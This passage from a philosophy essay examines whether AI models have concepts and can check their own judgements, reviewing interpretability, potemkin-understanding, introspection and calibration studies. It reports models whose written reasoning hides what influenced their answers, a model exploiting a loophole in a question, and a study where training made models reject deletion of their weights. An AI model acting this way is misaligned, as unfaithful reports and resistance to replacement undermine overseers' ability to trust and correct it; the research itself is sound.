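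This answers Cahen's worry better than Brewer's, since a perceiver could have a point of view without being able to think about it. Brewer in effect applies the justificatory standard to reasons as well as to concepts. An infant who sees a ball roll behind a chair and crawls round to find it seems to have a reason to look there, though she cannot consider whether it is a good one. If that is enough to have a reason, nonconceptual experience can provide reasons, and McDowell's main argument for conceptualism fails.

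## Do AI systems sort and apply concepts well enough to have them?

An infant who crawls around a chair after a ball will probably grow up to talk about balls, which is one reason to credit her with the concept early. We have no comparable reason to credit a machine with concepts, so whether it has them has to depend on how well it sorts things, what it can do with the categories, and what researchers find when they look inside it.

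### Accidental cues

Early image classifiers, programs that learn to label pictures from labelled examples, often sorted well for the wrong reason. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for AI systems, describes classifiers that relied on the grass around cows and so failed to recognise a cow on a beach. Programs that answered questions about pictures also relied on shortcuts. If "yellow" was the right answer to 80 per cent of the training questions about bananas, a program could do well without using the picture. Researchers responded by reversing the proportions in the test, so that "yellow" was right for only 20 per cent of the banana questions.

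*GridVQA-X* (2026) shows that a perfect score can hide a model's reliance on an accidental cue. The experimenters deliberately trained a model on picture questions it could answer without working out how the objects were arranged, and it got every one right. When they added objects that made the shortcut misleading, its accuracy fell to 49 per cent.

Other tests withhold evidence. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) tested 14 models that accept text, pictures and sound. Given only the text of four-option questions, the models scored 9 to 23 percentage points above chance. Given all the evidence, they scored about 45 to 55 points above chance, so most of their success depended on the pictures and sound. Researchers can also change a problem so that the usual method no longer works, as in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*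 (2026). Where a model could solve the original problem, the failure rate on the altered version ranged from 36 per cent for weaker models to 3 per cent for stronger ones. But in the clearest case, seven of the nine model set-ups gave the wrong answer the researchers had predicted.

A model can also find a rule that fits the examples it is given but uses a different concept from the one being tested. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave three models the 480 puzzles of ConceptARC, which involve 16 concepts such as INSIDE and SAME. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The models received the grids as rows of digits, with an arbitrary digit for each colour. In one puzzle, the rule is to remove the top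 and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by colour number, and removing the first two. This fitted the examples, but it treated the colour codes as quantities and produced the wrong grid.

OpenAI's o3 solved 77 per cent of the puzzles in this form, and people, who saw them as pictures, solved 73 per cent. But the models' stated rules captured the intended concept considerably less often than people's. When the models had to work from pictures without programming tools, they solved only 4 to 7 per cent, although a substantial share of their stated rules were the intended ones. So accuracy can overstate or understate what a model has worked out. Gemini's odd rule does not show that it lacked the concept TOP, since a system can have a concept and fail to use it.

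### Looking inside a language model

Researchers can record and alter everything that happens inside a language model, which they can't do with a pigeon. A model converts each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them in many successive steps. A list of a thousand numbers defines a point in a space with a thousand dimensions. Interpretability researchers look for directions in this space, called features, that correspond to particular subjects. The activations might lie further along one direction when the text is about bridges and further along another when it is about slurs. A model seems to have far more features than dimensions, so each number contributes to many features. To separate them, researchers train a second program, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each list by adding together a few directions from a large stock.

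The best-known example comes from a 2024 study by Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, which Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz discuss in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. Templeton's team found a feature in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the model received the name, a description such as "the colored bridge in SF", text in another language or a photograph. The feature's activation was strongest for the Golden Gate Bridge and weak for similar bridges and other sights in San Francisco, which suggests that it was not a feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general.

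The researchers then changed the feature's strength to see its effect. Claude normally answered questions about its physical form by saying that it was an AI and had none. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its usual maximum, Claude said that it was the Golden Gate Bridge and described its orange colour and its towers. It also steered conversations on other subjects back to the bridge.

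This is close to what Colin Allen and Marc Hauser wanted from animals, a representation that does not depend on any one way of perceiving the thing it represents. It is also better evidence than the pigeon experiments, which left open whether a bird was using one general category or many remembered pictures. Other features are more abstract. One for transport infrastructure responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes. Another team found a feature for eyes that responded to the colon in a typed smiling face.

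Beckmann and Queloz point out that a feature can reliably correlate with a thing without representing it, since any system that predicts text well will contain internal quantities that correlate with what the text is about. They draw on recent work that also requires the feature to help cause the model's behaviour concerning the thing, and the model to use the feature in a way that explains its success. They think that amplifying the feature shows that the model uses it. But this doesn't seem to show that the feature explains the model's success, because the amplification made Claude answer wrongly. A more direct test would be to switch the feature off and see whether the model could still answer ordinary questions about the bridge.

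Claude's claim to be a bridge also raises the question of what makes a use of a concept mistaken, which the pigeon's sorting alone could not settle. One answer is that a state has the function of representing something if a selection process kept it because it represented that thing. Mollo and Millière, whom Beckmann and Queloz cite, argue that training is such a process, so activating the bridge feature for something else counts as an error. This gives the model a standard that does not depend on what anyone says about a particular answer. But training rewards a model for predicting text, and what helps it predict text about the bridge might be a state that tracks talk of the bridge rather than the bridge itself. The pigeons presented the same difficulty, because the pictures with people in them were also the ones that brought food.

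In *Reify This*, Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) argue that interpretability research as a whole treats abstractions and statistical artefacts as if they were real things. The amplification experiment is a partial answer, because changing the feature changed what Claude said in a specific way. But it does not show that the researchers' label for the feature is right, or that the model can draw the inferences people draw about bridges.

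### Working out a concept from its description

If a model has a concept, it should be able to identify it from different descriptions. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, tested this with a reverse dictionary. They gave a model some descriptions paired with the right words, then asked it for the word that matched a new description. "Earth's natural satellite" and "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky" should both lead to "moon". The main model they studied, Meta's open model LLaMA3-70B, gave exactly the expected word for 79.5 per cent of the descriptions after one example and for 89.5 per cent after 24. Scrambling the words of a description made it less accurate, so it was using word order as well as the words themselves.

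The model might have been looking up answers rather than inferring them. To test this, Xu and colleagues included a misleading example that paired the description they would ask about with a random symbol. When this was the only example, the model copied the symbol. As they added correct examples of other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word instead. They conclude that the model uses the relations among concepts. The result shows that the model was not just copying from the examples it was given, but a model that had learned a similar dictionary entry during training could also have ignored the symbol.

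Their stronger evidence concerns how the representations relate to one another. The researchers measured how similar the model's representation of each concept was to its representation of every other concept. The pattern of similarities after 24 examples correlated at 0.97 with the pattern after 120, so it barely depended on which examples the model had seen. Among the other models they tested, those with patterns closer to LLaMA3-70B's also did better on a range of language and reasoning tasks (a correlation of 0.83). LLaMA3-70B's similarities correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings of pairs of concepts, compared with 0.46 for FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed representation. When people picked the odd one out from pictures of three objects, the model's representations predicted their choice 52 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

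This suggests that much of the way people organise concepts can be learned from text. Learning from text may work less well for abstract concepts. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeats two experiments in which people listed properties of abstract concepts. Models relied more on verbal associations than people did, and larger models' answers did not seem any closer to people's. A model could therefore have the concept JUSTICE but a rather different conception of it from ours, just as the zoologist and the four-year-old have different conceptions of animals.

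### Defining a concept and failing to apply it

A correct definition may show less about a language model than about a person. Marina Mancoridis and colleagues make this idea precise, and test it, in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They define an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that assigns 1 to whatever it counts as valid, such as a good definition or a real example, and 0 to everything else. Let *f*\* be the correct interpretation and *H* the set of interpretations that people might have. A set of questions *S* is a "keystone" if it is the smallest set for which this holds:

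if *f* is in *H* and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

For example, a person who correctly defines a haiku won't believe that its lines have five, eight and five syllables. A machine's interpretation might lie outside *H*, the set of human interpretations. It could then answer every keystone question correctly and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the Potemkin legend.

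They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then looked at how they did on three other tasks with the concepts they had defined correctly:

- **Classification:** deciding whether something is an example. The material included poems, games devised by economics students, and Reddit posts in which psychologists had looked for biases.
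- **Generation:** producing an example that meets extra conditions, such as a literary device in a passage about friendship that includes the word "gravity".
- **Editing:** changing something so that it becomes an example or stops being one, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing part.

The researchers reported error rates, or "potemkin rates", of 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. A model that guessed would get half the classification questions wrong, so they doubled that error rate to make 1 stand for guessing. The models therefore misclassified about 27 per cent of the examples. The other two rates are not doubled, so the models failed 40 per cent of the time at generation and editing.

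Critics have questioned the comparison with people, since students often memorise definitions they cannot apply, and a correct definition may not show that a person has the concept either. The study had no human comparison group. Mancoridis and colleagues rely instead on selected mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make. They also tried crediting a model with the concept only if it classified examples correctly as well as defining the concept, but models that met this stricter standard were only modestly more reliable in their later answers. This answers part of the objection, but it doesn't show how people would have done.

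Some of the tasks required more than having the concept, such as the arithmetic needed to devise a game in which one player should choose the first option with a particular probability. Mancoridis and colleagues collected only one generated example per model and concept, and the results varied widely. Every game Gemini 2.0 produced was wrong, while Claude 3.5 made no mistakes in generating examples of psychological biases.

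Another of their experiments tested whether models were consistent, so it needed no comparison with people. They asked nine models to produce examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked each model in a separate conversation to classify what it had produced. GPT-4o's classifications contradicted its earlier answers 32 per cent of the time. Burge's patient, by contrast, was consistently wrong about arthritis, so he had a definite belief for his doctor to correct. But o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, was inconsistent only 1.5 per cent of the time. On a harder test, in which models graded right and subtly wrong answers to questions they had written, o3-mini misgraded about a third of the answers.

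### How newer models do

All those scores are for models that companies have since replaced. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) adapted the test for five leading models of early 2026, using 400 public grid puzzles similar to those in ConceptARC. For each puzzle, a model had to write a program that carried out the puzzle's rule, judge whether five pairs of grids followed it, produce a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid. Each task took place in a new conversation.

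The models solved 63 to 89 per cent of the puzzles in the ordinary way, but passed all five tasks on only 21 to 58 per cent. Part of this drop is arithmetic, since five tests offer more chances to fail than one. The closest comparison with the 2025 study is how often a model went wrong on a puzzle after writing a correct program for it. These percentages follow from the published counts:

| Model | Wrong when judging pairs | Wrong when producing a pair | Wrong when working backwards |
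|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.8% | 17.7% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.6% | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6% | 16.9% | 7.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 7.5% | 17.7% | 6.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 16.6% | 22.4% | 14.5% |

Rejecting every pair would give an error rate of about 29 per cent. These results can't be compared directly with the 2025 figures, because grid puzzles and literary devices are too different, but the gap between stating a rule and sorting by it is small for the best of these models. They are less reliable at producing examples. The models were mostly on low-effort settings, which affects the results. When Claude Opus 4.6 could not reason before answering, the share of puzzles on which it passed every task fell from 38 to 22 per cent.

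The results were worse on 50 new puzzles that could not have been in the models' training data. No model passed all five tasks on more than 8 per cent of them. GPT-5.4 accepted 47 per cent of the wrong answers that people had made or designed for these puzzles, but rejected nearly all the program-generated ones. GPT-5.4 was also less consistent than one round of testing suggested. The researchers retested it ten times, with new examples, on each of 20 public puzzles where it had passed every task, and it failed at least once on 15 of them.

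A similar gap appears in more practical work. In the environmental science study, a model might correctly describe a quantity in its notes as an average over a layer, then treat it in the calculation as a flow through the surface. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tests small models on market games. GPT-4.1-mini often stated the right principle but acted on it in only 1 of 135 cases. GPT-5-mini did better, but in most conditions it also stated the principle more often than it followed it.

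The discrimination standard requires sorting examples correctly, so a pigeon that sorts trees passes even though it can't define them. A model that defines slant rhyme but cannot pick out examples fails. By this standard, the 2025 study is evidence that its models lacked some of these concepts, or grasped them unreliably, however well they could define them. The abstract of *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* states more generally that such unfamiliar patterns of success and failure may reveal parts of what we mean by "concept" that earlier research overlooked.

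### New combinations

Language models can write a sentence about almost any combination of things, but the sentence might come more from familiar word patterns than from concepts. A better test gives a model familiar parts in a new arrangement and checks whether it can use the result. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built 1,600 new puzzles this way for *ConceptARC at Scale*. Each puzzle combines a scene, a way of selecting things in it, and an action to perform on them. One puzzle might require recolouring whatever is inside a rectangle, and another might require recolouring whatever is above an object in the same scene.

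The best open model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5 per cent of the test grids. It did well with CENTRE (83 per cent) and much worse with ORDER (40 per cent) and COUNT (33 per cent). Each puzzle had ten test grids, and every model got all ten right on fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles. These results show that the models could not reliably use the combined concepts. They do not show that the models could not combine them, because a model can also fail by, for instance, choosing the wrong rule or making a slip in a large grid.

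Mondorf and colleagues also found that the models' internal representations of whole puzzles grouped more by operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving, than by concepts such as INSIDE. This doesn't show that the models lack INSIDE, because a representation of a whole puzzle may reflect its most prominent part. The grouping is some evidence for recombination, since it suggests that a model represents "remove" similarly whatever object it has to remove and wherever that object is.

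In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), models had to work with invented laws of physics, such as one in which force equals mass times velocity. They had to relate MASS and FORCE in a way that contradicts nearly all the training text on the subject. The models passed every stage in 6 of 15 trials with the easiest set of laws and in none of 15 with the hardest. People who had studied Newton might also make mistakes, so the result is hard to interpret without knowing how they would do.

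### Thinking about what is absent

Elisabeth Camp's requirement of stimulus independence is awkward to apply to a language model. Camp wanted to know whether a thinker can go beyond what its current situation prompts, and a language model's current situation is the text it has received. A text-only model always uses DOG in the absence of dogs, which is independence in one sense, but a model that talks about dogs because someone asked about them is more like the bee that represents distant flowers only when another bee dances.

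Models go further than this. A ConceptARC puzzle contains no mention of insides or tops, so a model that states a rule about them has introduced those concepts on its own. Many different texts can lead a model to the same concept, and it can use that concept to classify, explain or write a story. This is a much wider range than the bee's. The model's case still differs from the chimpanzee's, because the chimpanzee thinks about hidden termites to get something it wants, while a person usually sets the model's task.

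The philosopher Nicholas Shea describes a richer kind of thinking with concepts in his reply to commentators in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*. He thinks that when people deliberate, their concepts draw on special-purpose systems for perception, movement, space and value. To judge whether a sofa will fit through a door, for example, someone can imagine turning it. The results come together in what he calls a "global playground", an overall representation of the situation, while working memory and attention keep the process on track. Shea thinks current chatbots do not think this way, but he accepts that developers might add what is missing. He also suggests that a model that has learned from text how similar colours are to one another may already have something like a special-purpose system for colour.

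Shea does not conclude that language models lack concepts. He treats "concept" as a theoretical term that we could define narrowly, by the capacity for general-purpose combination, or richly, by everything that human deliberation involves. Under the narrow definition, young children, some computer systems and perhaps some animals would have concepts. But having concepts in this sense would not explain why people are so good at working out what to do in unfamiliar situations.

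### What each version of the standard implies

If reliable sorting is enough, current models have many concepts, including most of the everyday ones that people write about. We have to judge each concept separately, and the answer depends on how much error we allow. A model that misjudges 3 per cent of cases after stating the rule is probably as reliable as many people, but the same model missed nearly half of the human errors in new puzzles.

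Models like Claude 3 Sonnet do well on Allen and Hauser's requirement, because one feature in the model responds to names, descriptions and photographs of the same bridge. Meini and Paternoster require a creature to pick out a property through more than one sense. A text-only model fails this requirement however many languages it handles, but a model that also takes images passes if we count its image input as a sense. A model should also be able to meet Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels's requirement for the concept GREEN, because it can report an object's colour or its shape depending on the question, and can treat green as an alternative to red.

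Models easily satisfy Peter Carruthers's version of the recombination requirement, which is only that each concept combine with some others. Evans's Generality Constraint is harder to assess. It requires a thinker to be able to entertain every sensible combination of its concepts, not to reason well with each one, so a model can fail a puzzle about order or counting without violating it. Producing the right sentence satisfies the constraint only if the sentence expresses a thought. Models do fairly well on Camp's requirement if we measure stimulus independence by the range of prompts and uses, but less well if the thinker must also have purposes of its own. Only Shea's rich notion clearly excludes the language models he discusses, and it would also exclude some of the animals and young children that the other versions include.

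## Can AI systems check and justify their own judgements?

When asked, a chatbot will usually say how sure it is of an answer, sometimes as a percentage. But it could have learned to do this from text in which people say how sure they are, without having any way to tell whether its answer is right. A model's statements about itself therefore help to show that it meets the reflective or justificatory standard only if they depend on whatever produces its answers. Researchers have tested this by comparing what models say about themselves with how well they perform and with what happens inside them.

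### Confidence and accuracy

In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues asked 15 models 200 questions with four options each. Some involved arithmetic or moving objects. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. For each answer, the model also had to state the probability *p* that it was right. The researchers then averaged this quantity over all the questions:

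(*p* − *y*)²

Here *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. A model that guessed every time and gave its confidence as 25 per cent, its actual chance of being right, would score about 0.19.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103 (lower is better), while five of the models did worse than an honest guesser. One person took the same test, with internet access but only a minute per question, and scored 0.105. The score also rewards correct answers, and Gemini got 82.7 per cent right to the person's 70.5. If each had given their overall accuracy as their confidence on every question, Gemini would have scored 0.143 and the person 0.208. Varying their confidence from question to question therefore halved the person's score but cut Gemini's by only a little over a quarter. One person's result is limited evidence about people in general, but Gemini's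 confidence did carry some information about which of its answers were wrong.

Other tests give less favourable results. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98 per cent confidence and was right about 82 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 stated confidence close to its accuracy, and was only mildly overconfident when the evidence it needed was buried. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on a narrower task, guessing an author's age from a piece of writing. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when the model was wrong.

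Research mathematics is a harder test, because nobody knows the answers in advance. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. They excluded 13 that were already solved or badly stated. On the other 87, the model gave itself an average chance of 62 per cent, which implies about 54 successes, but it settled nine. Some of this overconfidence may come from the selection, since anyone who picks the most promising-looking problems will pick many that are harder than they look. But the model's ranking was informative. When a conjecture it settled was compared with one it did not, the settled one had the higher estimated probability about 71 per cent of the time.

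Psychologists call these two aspects of self-assessment "bias" and "sensitivity". A thinker that is always too sure of itself, but less so when it is wrong, has a strong bias and some sensitivity. Sensitivity matters more for the reflective standard because it shows that something in the thinker varies with its errors, though not that the thinker represents its own state of mind. A weak tendency to give any one answer could be enough to lower a model's stated confidence, as in Peter Carruthers's account of the monkeys and dolphins. It is also unclear whether stated confidence measures a degree of belief. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) reviews an argument that every current method of measuring a model's degrees of belief is unreliable. For example, randomness in generating text affects what a model reports, and the probability it gives to a string of words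 is not the probability it gives to a claim.

### Finding their own mistakes

A model might detect a likely error and not correct it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested models on the same kinds of mistake, placed either in a user's text or in the model's own answer. Claude Sonnet 4 was 41 per cent less likely to correct a mistake in its own answer, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was 53 per cent less likely. The models had the knowledge to catch these errors. Adding "Wait" after the mistake removed most of the difference, and "But" and "However" also helped.

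One explanation is that most human writing in the training data is finished text, in which people rarely say that their last sentence was wrong. Developers have since trained many models to reason at length before answering, and those models often write "wait" on their own. But even a model that can catch its mistakes may not check for them. In the potemkin study, GPT-4o often rejected its own examples when it was given them again, but it had not questioned them when it wrote them.

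Colin Allen requires only that a creature detect some of its errors, which models do, and that it learn to sort better as a result, which is harder to apply to them. A vervet monkey that stops giving the eagle call for falling leaves retains what it learned. A model that notices it has mislabelled a poem can label the next one correctly in the same conversation, but its parameters normally stay fixed after release, so it starts the next conversation with the same tendency to mislabel. Errors do change the parameters during training, but the developers' scoring system, rather than the model, usually detects them.

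### Planting a concept

Neither test shows whether a model can report on what is happening inside it. To check such a report, researchers need to know what is happening inside the model, and one way to know is to cause it themselves. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes experiments of this kind that Anthropic first published in October 2025. To get a pattern specific to a word, he recorded a Claude model's activations in response to "Tell me about" followed by that word, and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it, asked whether it detected one, and added the pattern to its activations while it processed the question and wrote its answer.

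The technique resembles the one that made Claude claim to be the Golden Gate Bridge, but here the aim was to have Claude notice the change. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported detecting a thought, named the right concept, did both coherently, and reported the detection before mentioning the concept. The last requirement excludes cases where the model starts writing about the sea, for example, and infers from its own words that something is wrong. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials across 50 concepts. When Lindsey planted nothing, the released models never claimed to detect anything in 100 trials.

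To check whether planting a concept simply makes a model more likely to say yes, Lindsey planted concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no. He found no increase in yes answers. But when he did not explain the set-up and asked only whether Claude was experiencing anything unusual, only two answers in 50 suggested that it had noticed the planted concept. Even the successful answers included details that he could not verify and that Claude may have made up, such as how the thought felt.

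Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness. A model's report about its internal state must be accurate, it must depend causally on that state, and that dependence must not run through the model's earlier output. The model must also represent the state *as* its own, rather than just turning a tendency to say "bread" into the word "bread". Lindsey says he has only indirect evidence that models meet this last criterion, and most of the later dispute has been about it.

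### Knowing that something is odd

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. Alibaba's Qwen model reported a planted concept in 4 to 54 per cent of trials, depending on where the researchers planted it, but named the right one in only 1 to 14 per cent. Three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words with no apparent connection to the planted concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is.

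The answers to their control questions are another reason for caution. At one setting, with a concept planted, Qwen said in 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At that setting it reported thoughts injected into itself more often than it gave either of those answers, so a general tendency to say yes does not explain the whole effect.

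*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that detecting a change and identifying it depend on largely separate parts of a model. A version of Google's Gemma that had learned only to predict text claimed to detect an injected thought about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. Models could tell the difference only after further training on preferred and rejected answers. This training also seems to teach models to deny having inner states. When the experimenters suppressed the tendency to refuse requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 11 to 64 per cent, and its false alarms from 0 to 7 per cent. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that another Qwen model denied injections although its activations showed signs of them. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9 per cent of injections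 instead of 0.3 per cent.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that none of this need involve self-monitoring. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. They added trials that left the activations alone but used a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injected thoughts. Even when offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models could not reliably tell altered activations from a manipulated prompt. A simple program could also print "my activations were altered" whenever some quantity passed a threshold, and it would be right without monitoring itself in any interesting sense. The researchers could not repeat their test on Lindsey's Claude models, which are not available outside Anthropic in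 the form he used.

Zou, Sun and colleagues replied in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026). They planted a concept at one of ten places in a fixed text and asked three small models which place it was, or whether there was none. The models averaged 44 to 66 per cent correct, compared with 10 per cent for guessing among the ten places, though the researchers had chosen the concepts because the models located them well. Random changes of the same size did not have this effect. One group of components influenced whether a model reported a change, and another group influenced which place it named. Zou and colleagues hold that detecting an internal anomaly *is* introspection if the report depends on the anomaly in the right way.

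The same disagreement arose over the monkeys. The components inside these models may respond to an odd activation without representing it as odd, much as the fuse responds to a current. The comparison fits less well when a model locates the change, because it has to use the information to answer a question about itself. But locating the change does not yet show that the model has anything like the thought that one of its states is out of place.

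These experiments matter less for concept possession than they might seem to. The reflective standard requires a thinker to recognise that it may have misclassified a mushroom, but not to describe the internal state that produced the classification, which people cannot do either. So a model could fail every one of these tests and still notice that it had wrongly called a death cap edible.

### Where self-descriptions come from

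A model may report correctly on itself without inspecting itself. Language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how random their choice of words is. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses a model that correctly identified its own temperature after writing a sentence, but another model could identify it equally well by reading the sentence. The first model therefore lacked what philosophers call privileged access, which people have to their own hunger because they can know about it without watching themselves eat. In other experiments, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But models' judgements about whether a sentence was grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than those of other models.

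Self-descriptions can also come from training. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained five models on short dialogues in which the model identified itself with, for example, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) but expressed no wishes. Afterwards, the models rejected a proposal to replace and delete those weights 45 percentage points more often. So a model's description of itself can match its behaviour because the description shaped the behaviour, not because the model examined itself.

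In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) explains that accurate reports are rare because ordinary training never shows a model its own internal states, so it cannot learn which words describe them. For example, some models send each piece of text to a few of their many specialised parts, and a person would need a record of the computation to find out which part handled the word "cat". Geiping trained models to answer questions like this, marking their answers against the record, and they learned to report several kinds of internal state. Models' usual inability to report these states therefore seems to be a gap in training rather than a permanent limit.

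### How Claude adds and how it says it adds

A model's explanation of how it did a sum can be very different from the method it used. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One route estimates the answer as roughly 92. A parallel route uses only the final digits and finds that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

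Claude's explanation is a good justification, because anyone who doubts that the sum is 95 could use it to check. But it is a false account of how Claude got the answer. Claude learned to add by being trained to produce right answers, and it learned to explain addition from people who were taught it at school. Nothing in its training required its explanations to match its method.

Anthropic's later paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggests more generally that a model has a small set of internal representations that it can put into words, hold in mind on request and use in several steps of reasoning, alongside much more processing that it cannot report. When researchers suppressed this set, models still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. If the parallel routes for addition lie outside the set, Claude could not have described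 them, though it might still report accurately on other things it was reasoning about.

### People who give false reasons

People also sincerely give wrong explanations for their choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. About 40 per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when the experimenters suggested it.

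In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues reported an effect they called choice blindness. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, an experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. The rest of the time, they gave reasons for a choice they had not made, sometimes citing features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

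In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into Claude's answer and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally answered that the word was an accident. If Lindsey also planted the concept of bread in Claude's earlier activations, Claude tended to accept the word as intended. Claude was fooled, as Johansson's participants were, but its answer depended on something like a check against its earlier state. The participants who defended the wrong photograph had apparently made no such check, or had made it badly.

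These findings rule out the simple argument that models lack concepts because they misreport how they think. The shoppers had the concept STOCKING, just as chicken-sexers who cannot name their cues have MALE. The findings do not show that models and people are equally good at explaining themselves. People are often right about why they did something when they deliberated first, as when someone takes an umbrella because of the forecast.

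### What written reasoning leaves out

The closest thing a language model has to deliberation is the reasoning that many models write before they answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether this reasoning mentions what influenced the answer. In one test, they gave models several worked examples in which the right answer was always the first option. The models became more likely to choose the first option on a new question, but gave other reasons for their choice. The researchers read 426 explanations for biased answers across their tests, and one mentioned the bias.

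Models trained to reason at length do better, though not well. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Both models are now old. On this crude measure they did no worse than the shoppers, none of whom mentioned position, but the shoppers explained their choices afterwards, while the models wrote their reasoning before answering.

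Written reasoning that leaves out an influence on the answer is a different problem from written reasoning that has no effect on the answer. Models can solve some problems only by writing out steps, so the text must contribute something. Yet Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the logical validity of the steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is right. Some models did better after training on invalid or nonsensical reasoning. When a person writes out a calculation, each line normally depends on the one before, but we have to check whether this is true of a model.

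### Proofs that a computer has checked

These doubts don't affect whether a proof is valid. In November 2026, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Both have versions in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. The nine conjectures that ChatGPT settled for Khaitan and colleagues also have Lean proofs. Lean proofs give more complete reasons than people normally give for anything, including most of their mathematics.

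Lean checks the reasoning but not whether the formal statement expresses what a mathematician meant. Two of ChatGPT's other answers relied on the question's wording leaving out a condition. In one, setting a number *a* to zero made an equation place no real restriction, so the answer was correct but did not address the intended problem. For some of the harder results, the Lean version also assumes certain geometrical facts because Lean's library does not yet cover them. Khaitan and colleagues had one model translate each formal statement back into English and another compare the result with the original. On an early draft, this caught a missing condition without which one statement would have had no content.

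A student who finds a loophole in an exam question usually knows that it is a loophole. It is unclear whether ChatGPT knew it had found one. If it did not, it was weak in a part of the standard for justification that Lean does not test, which is knowing what the conclusion was supposed to be about.

### Holding a belief for a reason

Someone can give a valid justification for a belief without holding the belief because of it. A juror might think a defendant guilty because of his accent, then explain the verdict by citing the fingerprints. Even if the fingerprints are conclusive, they were not the juror's reason. Similarly, when Claude explains its addition, it cites facts that establish the answer but did not lead Claude to it.

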